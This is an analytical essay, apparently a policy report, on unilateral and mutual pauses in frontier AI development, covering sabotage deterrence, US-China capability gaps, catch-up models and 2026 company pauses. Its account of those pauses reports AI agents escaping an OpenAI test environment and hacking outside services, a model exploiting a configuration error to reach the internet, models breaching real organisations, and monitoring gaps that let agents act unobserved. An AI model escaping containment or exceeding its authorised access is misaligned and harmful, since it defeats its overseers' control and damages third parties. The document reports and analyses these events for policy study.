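Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that the threat of sabotage could restrain rivals who don't trust each other. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They reason that the major powers will watch each other closely because a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate the others. If one seems to be nearing superintelligence, its rivals will disable the project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, missiles, so a state that expects this has little reason to try.

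The threat could help a party that pauses alone, because it works without any promise from B and gives B something to lose, whereas an unconditional pause normally gives B nothing to lose. If B would gain 10 points from a successful secret project and lose 20 if A wrecked it, then under the earlier deterrence condition A would need more than a one-in-three chance of discovering and stopping the project in time.

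A must still be able to see B's project, and AI Frontiers argues that it probably could not. Chips and data centres are a poor guide to progress if better algorithms matter more, and a breakthrough may come faster than spies can report it. A would also have many laboratories to watch. If B stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, A might mistake this for a dangerous AI project and attack. Spying could also provoke B, especially since spies who can see B's progress can often steal its work.

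Hendrycks and his co-authors recognise part of the problem and want states to learn to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that serve consumers. Until they can, B could reasonably gamble that A would not attack. A needless attack would probably do far more harm than needlessly ending a pause, so A would want stronger evidence than a single alarm before attacking.

The threat is most credible against very large data centres, which are easy to find and hard to move. It would do much less to deter B from using a small hidden site, or from training a dangerous model in a data centre that also serves hospitals and banks.

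### Between a nuclear test and a biological laboratory

A large data centre is about as hard to hide as a nuclear test. Outsiders can find it and estimate its capacity, but, as with a uranium enrichment plant, they can do so without knowing whether its purpose is civilian. Below a certain size, data centres and nuclear tests are much harder to detect because there are so many harmless buildings and tremors. This detection limit is more useful for nuclear tests, because the data centre needed to develop a given AI capability gets smaller every year, while the explosion needed to prove a hydrogen bomb does not.

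Training inside a known data centre is more like production at a Biopreparat plant, where the same equipment could make medicines or weapons. But AI may be easier to check than biology. Inspectors could rerun a sample of a data centre's calculations to establish what the chips did, whereas inspectors who find anthrax in a laboratory still have to judge why it is there.

Research on algorithms resembles biological research even more closely, because a few people can do it in an ordinary building. Model weights are like a culture of microbes, which a thief can carry away in a small container and multiply.

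Fermi and Rabi's pledge against the hydrogen bomb relied on a rival having to explode one to be sure that it worked, and a nuclear test is obvious to outsiders. The public release of an AI model is just as obvious, but a developer can find out whether the model works by testing it inside the data centre, without anyone outside knowing.

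## What would happen to a rival if the AI leader paused

If American companies stopped improving their most powerful AI models and Chinese companies carried on, the Chinese companies could overtake them. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic, warning that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, puts the American lead at six to nine months and concludes that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

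Some of China's present speed comes from following the leader, so China would gradually slow down if the leader paused. The leader therefore needs to know its rival's catch-up time, meaning how long the rival would take to reach the point where the leader stopped. Both men treat the current lead as that time, which would be right if China kept its present speed. The actual time depends on how much of the rival's progress doesn't rely on the leader.

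### How far behind China is

A late-2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, collects the main estimates. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months. American companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, but China recovers about half of that lead through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of someone else's model. The article concludes that the United States could slow down and probably stay ahead.

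The seven-month figure comes from Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index of capability. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese model and counts back to the last time the best American model was no better. The gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months. The calculation dates models by their public release, which is its weakest point, because American companies often use their best models internally for months first, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The ChinaTalk article adds two months to the American lead to account for this difference, based on a personal estimate.

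Other estimates for 2026 vary with the measure and the month. Epoch AI finds that since January the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by four months on average. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the Chinese lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one set of coding tests. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the gap might widen to nine months, because Washington had restricted the rental of chips abroad and American companies had made distillation harder. A pause planned around the size of the lead would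 therefore depend on an estimate that is likely to change by several months within a year.

### What computing power and copying are worth

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, produced the other two figures. According to ChinaTalk, IFP counted the computing power Chinese companies rent abroad as well as what they own, and converted the 16-fold advantage into months using the past relation between computing power and capability. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling corresponds to a little over three months if all four count equally.

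This conversion uses each country's total computing power, but companies use only a fraction of theirs to train their best models. An earlier ChinaTalk article, *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, compares computing power to factory equipment. A firm with fewer production lines makes fewer goods, but it may still make one excellent product. If Chinese companies concentrate their chips on a few models, the American advantage amounts to less than 13 months, and copying explains less of China's progress than IFP thinks.

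For distillation, IFP had to rely on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. But a small model has much more to learn from a far better one than a strong Chinese model has to learn from a rival a few months ahead.

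Some people in the field think distillation matters less. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, says that copied data mostly gives a model its start, and that the big gains come later, from rewarding the model for success on tasks with checkable answers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that distillation helps some skills much more than others, and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* credits Chinese laboratories with innovations of their own.

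Rivals can also follow the leader without distillation. A company that waits a few months can buy the same training data for much less, steal the leader's methods, or hire people who know them. Sometimes knowing that something works is enough. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing a leading laboratory's breakthrough from limited public information. The ChinaTalk article therefore concludes that following the Americans is probably worth somewhat more than 6.5 months to China.

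At least one of IFP's figures is probably off, because 13 months less 6.5 is 6.5, about the observed gap, which leaves nothing for those other channels or for Chinese engineers using their chips better. Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington quoted by Hindustan Times, thinks a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation, a similar proportion to IFP's but from a lower starting point.

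### Why catching up can take longer than the lead

Gan treats the follower's speed as the sum of its own research and what it learns from the leader:

follower's speed = a + δ × gap,

where a is its own research and δ is the share of the gap in capability that diffusion closes each month. The follower learns quickly when the leader is far ahead and learns nothing more once it draws level.

Suppose the leader advances one unit a month and the follower stays six units behind. The follower gets 0.2 units of its monthly progress from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. If the leader paused, the follower would take longer to catch up than the six months it would need at its current speed, because it would have less left to copy each month.

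| Months after the halt | Remaining gap | Follower's monthly speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 |

If G is the gap when the leader halts, the catch-up time is

ln(1 + δG/a)/δ.

The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan took it and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project, then worked out how much diffusion would make them consistent. In the full model, where research speeds up as computing power grows and models improve, diffusion has to supply 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share. In the simple version above, the follower would catch up in just over eight months if diffusion supplied half of its speed, and in six months if diffusion supplied none.

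IFP's estimate can't settle this because it concerns how far behind China would be without copying, and Gan needs to know how fast China would advance. A country with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power could follow the leader's path 13 months behind but at the same speed, as long as its computing power grew equally fast. If the US paused, that country would reach the American level within about 13 months without copying anything more. It would take longer if its progress had depended on new American algorithms, which would stop arriving.

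The two sources also imply different speeds for China's own research. The follower in Gan's calibration does research as fast as 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power would allow, while IFP's ratio gives China about 6 per cent. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles the speed of research, so a follower with 6 per cent would do its own research nearly twice as fast as in the calibration. Gan reports a case close to this, in which the follower catches up in 9.1 months. That seems a better guess for China than 12 months, though it still depends on the model's other assumptions.

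### Slowing development or delaying release

The leader could develop new models more slowly, or develop them at full speed and release them later. ChinaTalk considers both, because they would affect a follower very differently.

A government could slow AI development by limiting the computing power companies use or restricting their use of AI to automate AI research. Companies that gave up half their computing power would reduce a 13-month lead to just under ten months, by IFP's conversion. ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose a good part of its lead under such limits, but not all of it.

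Gan's model is even more encouraging about keeping some lead. At full speed the leader puts half its computing power into research. It could cut that share to about 0.86 per cent and stay ahead indefinitely. As the follower drew level, it would have almost nothing left to copy, so the leader would only have to match the follower's own slow research. At 0.5 per cent the follower would overtake in about 20 months. With IFP's 16-fold ratio, the minimum would be nearer 3 per cent. But a leader at the minimum would have almost no lead and no time to respond to a surprise.

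Delaying the release of models does not slow their development. ChinaTalk reasons that if American companies held every new model back for six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the true gap between the two sides might hold steady or even widen.

The worked example above shows how this could happen if the follower can copy only released models and the leader holds each one back for six months. Nothing new comes out during the first six months, so the follower closes to within 1.9 units of the best public model. But the leader has advanced another 6 units in private, so the true gap has grown from 6 units to almost 8. In the long run, the follower settles 6 units behind the public models and 12 behind the private ones. In the first months, however, an outsider comparing public models would think the follower had nearly caught up, and politicians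 might well demand an end to the delay.

A release delay does not reduce the risk of an accident inside the leader's own laboratories. It protects the lead only if the follower learns mainly from released products, and the model's weights or the ideas behind it may leak during the delay. A rival that sees no new releases will struggle to tell a delay from a real pause.

The leader can try to reduce diffusion. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers in China still offer access to its models. Developers can also see what a model does when it writes and tests software, even if the company hides the model's reasoning. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Anthropic has argued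 that less distillation and tighter chip controls could give democracies a commanding lead by 2028, but the company would also gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors.

### When both sides pause

Gan also considers an agreement under which both countries stop improving their models but keep building data centres. Computing power doubles every six months in the calibration, so a follower that secretly resumed later in the pause would have more chips. The gap between the two countries stays the same, but the time the follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

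As catch-up time shrinks, the leader has less time to respond and needs more intensive monitoring to deter cheating. The cost of monitoring eventually exceeds what either country gains from the agreement. With Gan's chosen values, this happens when catch-up time drops below 6.89 months, so the agreement is worth keeping for both sides only until month 18.9.

| Change to the example | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last month both would keep the agreement |
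|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 12.0 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 12.0 | Never |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 12.0 | 10.9 |
| Both do the same safety research | 12.0 | 25.5 |
| Follower's own research is about twice as fast | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | 4.4 | Never |

The follower still starts six months behind in every row. A follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in less than six months, because it repeats the leader's recent work with more chips than the leader had at the time. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement with this follower could at least begin.

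These numbers come from an illustrative calibration, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. Gan says no evidence guides the values the model gives to survival and to control over AI, and the cost of monitoring is also a chosen number. The fall in catch-up time is a more reliable result because it requires only that the frontier stay frozen while computing power grows. Faster catch-up would also affect a leader that paused alone and hoped its rival had quietly done the same.

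A leader that is overtaken during a pause can still win the race. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader does nothing until the pause ends. The follower passes the leader after a year, but in Gan's calibration the leader restarts and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, at month 39.6, because the follower's own research is too slow to use its advantage. A follower that did its own research faster could easily change the outcome.

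Both countries remain in danger even if the leader stays ahead. In the scenario behind the model, a full-speed race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If the leader pauses alone for 12 months and does safety research, the chance drops to 29 per cent, assuming the first country to finish also removes the danger from the other's AI. If the follower instead carries on to the end, the pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 per cent. A leader that pauses alone to reduce the shared danger is therefore relying on being able to stop its rival later.

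### How a paused leader could lose

The case for a safe pause depends heavily on China staying short of chips, because it already has enough talent. Hindustan Times reports that more than half the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at the field's main conference, and 80,000 Hours adds that a growing number stay in China to work. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* identifies two obstacles: the difficulty of making advanced chips in large numbers and the poor software for Chinese chips. It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. China probably wouldn't overcome these obstacles during a six-month pause, but it might during a five-year pause like the one in Plan A.

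Chinese research could also change in response to the pause. Zhang Yiming, founder of the Chinese company ByteDance, has banned its AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that he thought companies that copy could at best keep closing the gap with the Americans and would hardly ever surpass them. If he is right, companies that mainly copy would slow down as they approached the paused leader's level, as Gan's equation predicts. But they would also have a much stronger reason to do original work. Gan's model has no term for this incentive, so it may overestimate how long a paused leader would stay ahead.

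Automated AI research is a more serious threat to a paused leader. If a model can do much of the work of building its successor, each advance makes the next one faster, and a follower that reaches that point first no longer needs anyone to copy. In Gan's model, which includes some of this acceleration, a leader at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing the top human experts, and makes half of that progress in about the last three months. A lead of a few months would therefore matter far more near the end than at the beginning. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese companies seem to have copied most and come closest to the Americans in software work, the skill that matters most for automating research.

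Finally, China might already be further ahead than its public models show, though the evidence so far suggests it isn't. Chinese companies have usually released their best models quickly, and a secret project would need chips that China is short of. Qian found that many people in Washington still worry about a secret Chinese advantage, and thinks this anxiety has more to do with psychology than with capability.

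However, that evidence comes from years in which the United States was not pausing. If the United States had paused and was watching for a reason to resume, a Chinese company that pulled ahead would have good reason to keep its best model private. American observers would see Chinese releases level off near the point where the United States had stopped, just as they would if China had run out of things to copy.

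## What AI companies and governments did about pausing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter whose signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted a joint pause that outsiders could verify, and a government moratorium if the companies refused. The companies kept training, and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company that July.

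Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023. In his view, models were then too weak to deceive people seriously or to act coherently on their own, so researchers could not have used the time to learn how to control models that can.

By the summer of 2026, AI models were breaking into other organisations' computers, and OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work without waiting for anyone else. The pauses were short, but they are the closest the AI industry has come to testing unilateral restraint.

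### Anthropic's promise and its new condition

Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes the policy as requiring Anthropic to add safeguards as its models reach certain levels of capability and risk. The company promised to pause training if its models outgrew those safeguards. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

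Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. This is a serious argument, because letting a more reckless rival take the lead could increase the danger to everyone. But the new condition weakens the promise most when competition is fiercest. The leading American companies often release competing models within weeks of each other, and none can see what the others are holding back, so a manager who wanted to carry on could nearly always argue that the company's lead was too small to require a pause.

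Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes a more positive case for staying in front. He says a leading company can start a "race to the top" on safety. For example, when recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, other companies become much more interested in it. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the whole field.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is drawing its competitors into both a race towards better safety practices and a race towards superintelligence. thezvi considers Anthropic's safety standards far too low to justify this, and points out that a company can also set an example from second place. Amodei concedes this, though he thinks the effect is weaker. Anthropic would therefore lose some, but not all, of its influence over other companies if it fell behind during a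 pause.

### What stopped in 2026

In July, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, broke out of a test environment at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company immediately stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided job by job what could restart.

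OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, which gave it another reason for caution. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

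Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. Anthropic said in a post on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI's next pause began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company said it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

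| Pause | What stopped | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Smaller training runs, other research, customer products |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The same |
| Anthropic, summer | External cyber evaluations and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Lower-risk training |
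| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Tests in which AI agents attacked OpenAI's own defences |

Both companies kept their staff, chips and data, so they could restart almost at once. The United States, by contrast, took almost eight months to resume atmospheric nuclear testing after the Soviet Union unexpectedly resumed its own tests in 1961. A software company wouldn't face that kind of delay after a two-week pause, though it might after a pause of several years.

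The pauses also reduced the American lead over China only slightly. If that lead is about seven months, 11 days is about 5 per cent of it. But OpenAI's closest competitors are American, and it said publicly that the summer's security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring is a permanent burden, which OpenAI estimates uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

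At the end of September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Shelving the release halted deployment, but OpenAI could still study and improve the model in private. Musk favours this kind of restraint. According to Outlook India, he thinks research is unlikely to slow but companies can withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model gives rivals less to copy, but it would not have prevented the July attack, which came from a test inside OpenAI.

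### What the pauses achieved

The companies stopped because their own models had become dangerous, so the fairest test is whether they reduced that danger. Some evidence suggests that OpenAI did. During the September pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune quotes OpenAI's finding that agents could escape, move between systems and reach the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws before it resumed training. One was in Brotli, a common data compression tool, so the search helped other companies too.

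No rival announced a pause in response. Anthropic's pause in August followed its own incidents. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but those concerns were about Meta's own model.

Several companies released or announced models while OpenAI was holding back. Hindustan Times reported the launch of Meta's Muse Glimmer on 10 August, and 9to5Mac reported Grok 4.6, from Musk's SpaceXAI, two days later. DeepSeek released a test model on 21 August, according to Bloomberg. During OpenAI's 11-day pause in September, Reuters covered the launch of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and 9to5Google covered the announcement of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Chinese companies had also made strong progress over the summer. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper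 Global Times, quotes a JPMorgan analysis that put Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 close to the American frontier.

These launches suggest that nobody felt obliged to wait. They don't show that anyone sped up to exploit the pauses, because the companies must have done most of the training earlier. A longer pause might produce a different response, since a competitor could hardly have changed its plans in 11 days.

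Outsiders could check very little about OpenAI's pause. The company resumed training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It had disclosed the pause by 25 September, so for about three weeks anyone relying on its last announcement would have wrongly believed that training was still paused. OpenAI may not have meant to hide the restart, but outsiders would have seen the same thing if a rival had resumed in secret.

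Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, had better access. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, they found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

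### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei published his first essay on pacing in September, a few days after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Employees had also signed an open letter on pacing the frontier, which Amodei linked to. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had begun to help build its successors, which could make progress too fast to control. He also feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like those at OpenAI, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

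Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China. Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he committed Anthropic to taking only the first step unilaterally.

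Under that commitment, the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. This is worth more than a speech because a company that meant to cut corners would have more to fear from the evaluators than an honest one would. Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November. But Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution says the arrangement will remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until the companies make firm public commitments. The company can still decide what the evaluators see and may be able to dismiss them.

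Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match the step within days. His promise was the clearest case of reciprocity in the episode, though it concerned inspection rather than a halt. Altman agreed that AI should progress more slowly than it could, and said that safety checks would be worth their considerable cost. He also argued that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an exemption from antitrust rules, which normally restrict agreements between competitors. He said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

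Others objected to letting the companies decide. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should police itself. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, similarly objected in public that a few powerful companies in one country would be setting the pace for everyone. A leader that wants a slowdown may well be sincere, but a general slowdown would also help it stay ahead.

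In his November essay Amodei, the best-known advocate of slowing down, proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. But he ruled out a general pause, the kind of moratorium that A is considering, as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay large benefits. He also believes companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

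### The American refusal

The American government initially rejected even the slower pace. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters that the country would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium and that the companies could regulate themselves.

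These statements depend on the assumption that any slowdown would soon put China ahead. A two-week halt to training and a five-year moratorium carry very different risks, but Johnson does not distinguish between them. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto thinks the United States could slow down without being overtaken because China is too far behind. He may be too confident, given how close some Chinese models came to the frontier that summer.

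The New Indian Express commentary also describes a model of a two-country race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the outcome depends partly on how much the winner expects to gain. A leader who believes that winning is all that matters places the highest possible value on it, which leaves the least room for agreement. In the terms used earlier, American officials are describing a prisoner's dilemma, but Amodei's warning about losing control of AI implies that the race may be closer to an assurance game, because the winner would also be in danger.

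### Beijing's reading

Chinese officials and commentators saw the slowdown as containment. The Insider, relaying a Washington Post report, says China's foreign ministry accused the heads of American AI companies of spreading threat narratives and provoking confrontation. A Global Times column called the proposal part of a "Cold War playbook", a phrase Alberto attributes to Xi Jinping, apparently by mistake. The minister of state security complained in a magazine article that some countries used talk of national security to deny others advanced technology. The Insider treats the article as a reply to the slowdown, but the passage it quotes is about export restrictions.

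Qi quotes a telecommunications analyst, Ma Jihua, who goes further and says, "No company will actually slow down". He thinks each company wants its competitors to hold back while it carries on. He was wrong about OpenAI, which had announced its two-week training pause a month before the article appeared and began another pause four days after it. But he had no independent way to confirm either pause, and customers could still use OpenAI's products throughout the first.

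Beijing's complaint about the proposal itself was better founded. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them, protect models from theft, and act against unauthorised distillation. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as wanting to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible". China would therefore be asked to join a slowdown while the democracies tried to widen their lead. In 2019 NATO refused a Russian missile moratorium because it would have frozen a Russian advantage, and China has a similar reason to be wary.

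Besides containment, Amodei wanted American companies to accept evaluators and speed limits themselves, and he invited China to negotiate. The Global Times column accused the Americans of trying to exclude China from governing AI, an accusation that is hard to reconcile with his invitation. When the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, Soviet officials didn't believe it, even though the renunciation demanded nothing from them. Amodei's proposal gives China a more concrete reason for suspicion than the Soviets had.

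The chip controls are reasonable in that a shortage of chips would hold China back whether or not it believed the Americans were sincere. But they also make the slowdown look like a competitive tactic. According to a commentary in The New Indian Express, the Leuven model suggests that a lagging country stops racing when it sees a catastrophe as more damaging, rather than when its chip supply shrinks. The commentary criticises Amodei for spending three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

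### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The American and Chinese governments were already talking before the pacing debate began. In May Bessent said they were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He did not think the talks would be happening if China were in the lead. If he was right, the American lead made it easier for Washington to negotiate. By the same reasoning, China might prefer to wait until it had caught up.

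After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Trump's preferred name for AI is "super intelligence") and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. The next meeting was due by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. If a Chinese company lost control of its agents during a secret project, Beijing would have to choose between giving a useful warning and keeping the project secret.

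On 10 November Bessent described planned exchanges on testing advanced models before release, keeping AI under human control, and reporting serious incidents. He did not say whether the channel for reporting incidents was working, according to the American government broadcaster VOA. Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected.

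Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions using AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved. He added that the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect this agreement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), is more general. In it, Xi calls for both countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the passage on AI doesn't mention military decisions.

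Trump had dismissed the danger two months earlier, but on 20 November he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" and said that super intelligence "may be too super". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports that there were no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

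None of this limits how fast either country may develop AI. Amodei's essay ranks possible agreements with China from easiest to hardest, and that ranking gives a rough measure of how far the talks had gone by early December.

| Possible agreement | What the two governments had announced |
|---|---|
| Ban narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | No such ban, though by the American account they agreed on human involvement in military decisions |
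| Test models before release | Planned exchanges about testing, but no shared requirement |
| Limit how fast AI can improve itself | Nothing |
| Substantially slow or pause all frontier development | Nothing |

Amodei compares the third of these to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers. The New Indian Express commentary replies that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside the way a satellite can count missiles. The military agreement is also hard to verify, because it restricts how a country uses AI. An observer who sees a missile launch cannot tell whether a person made the decision or just approved a machine's recommendation a second before.
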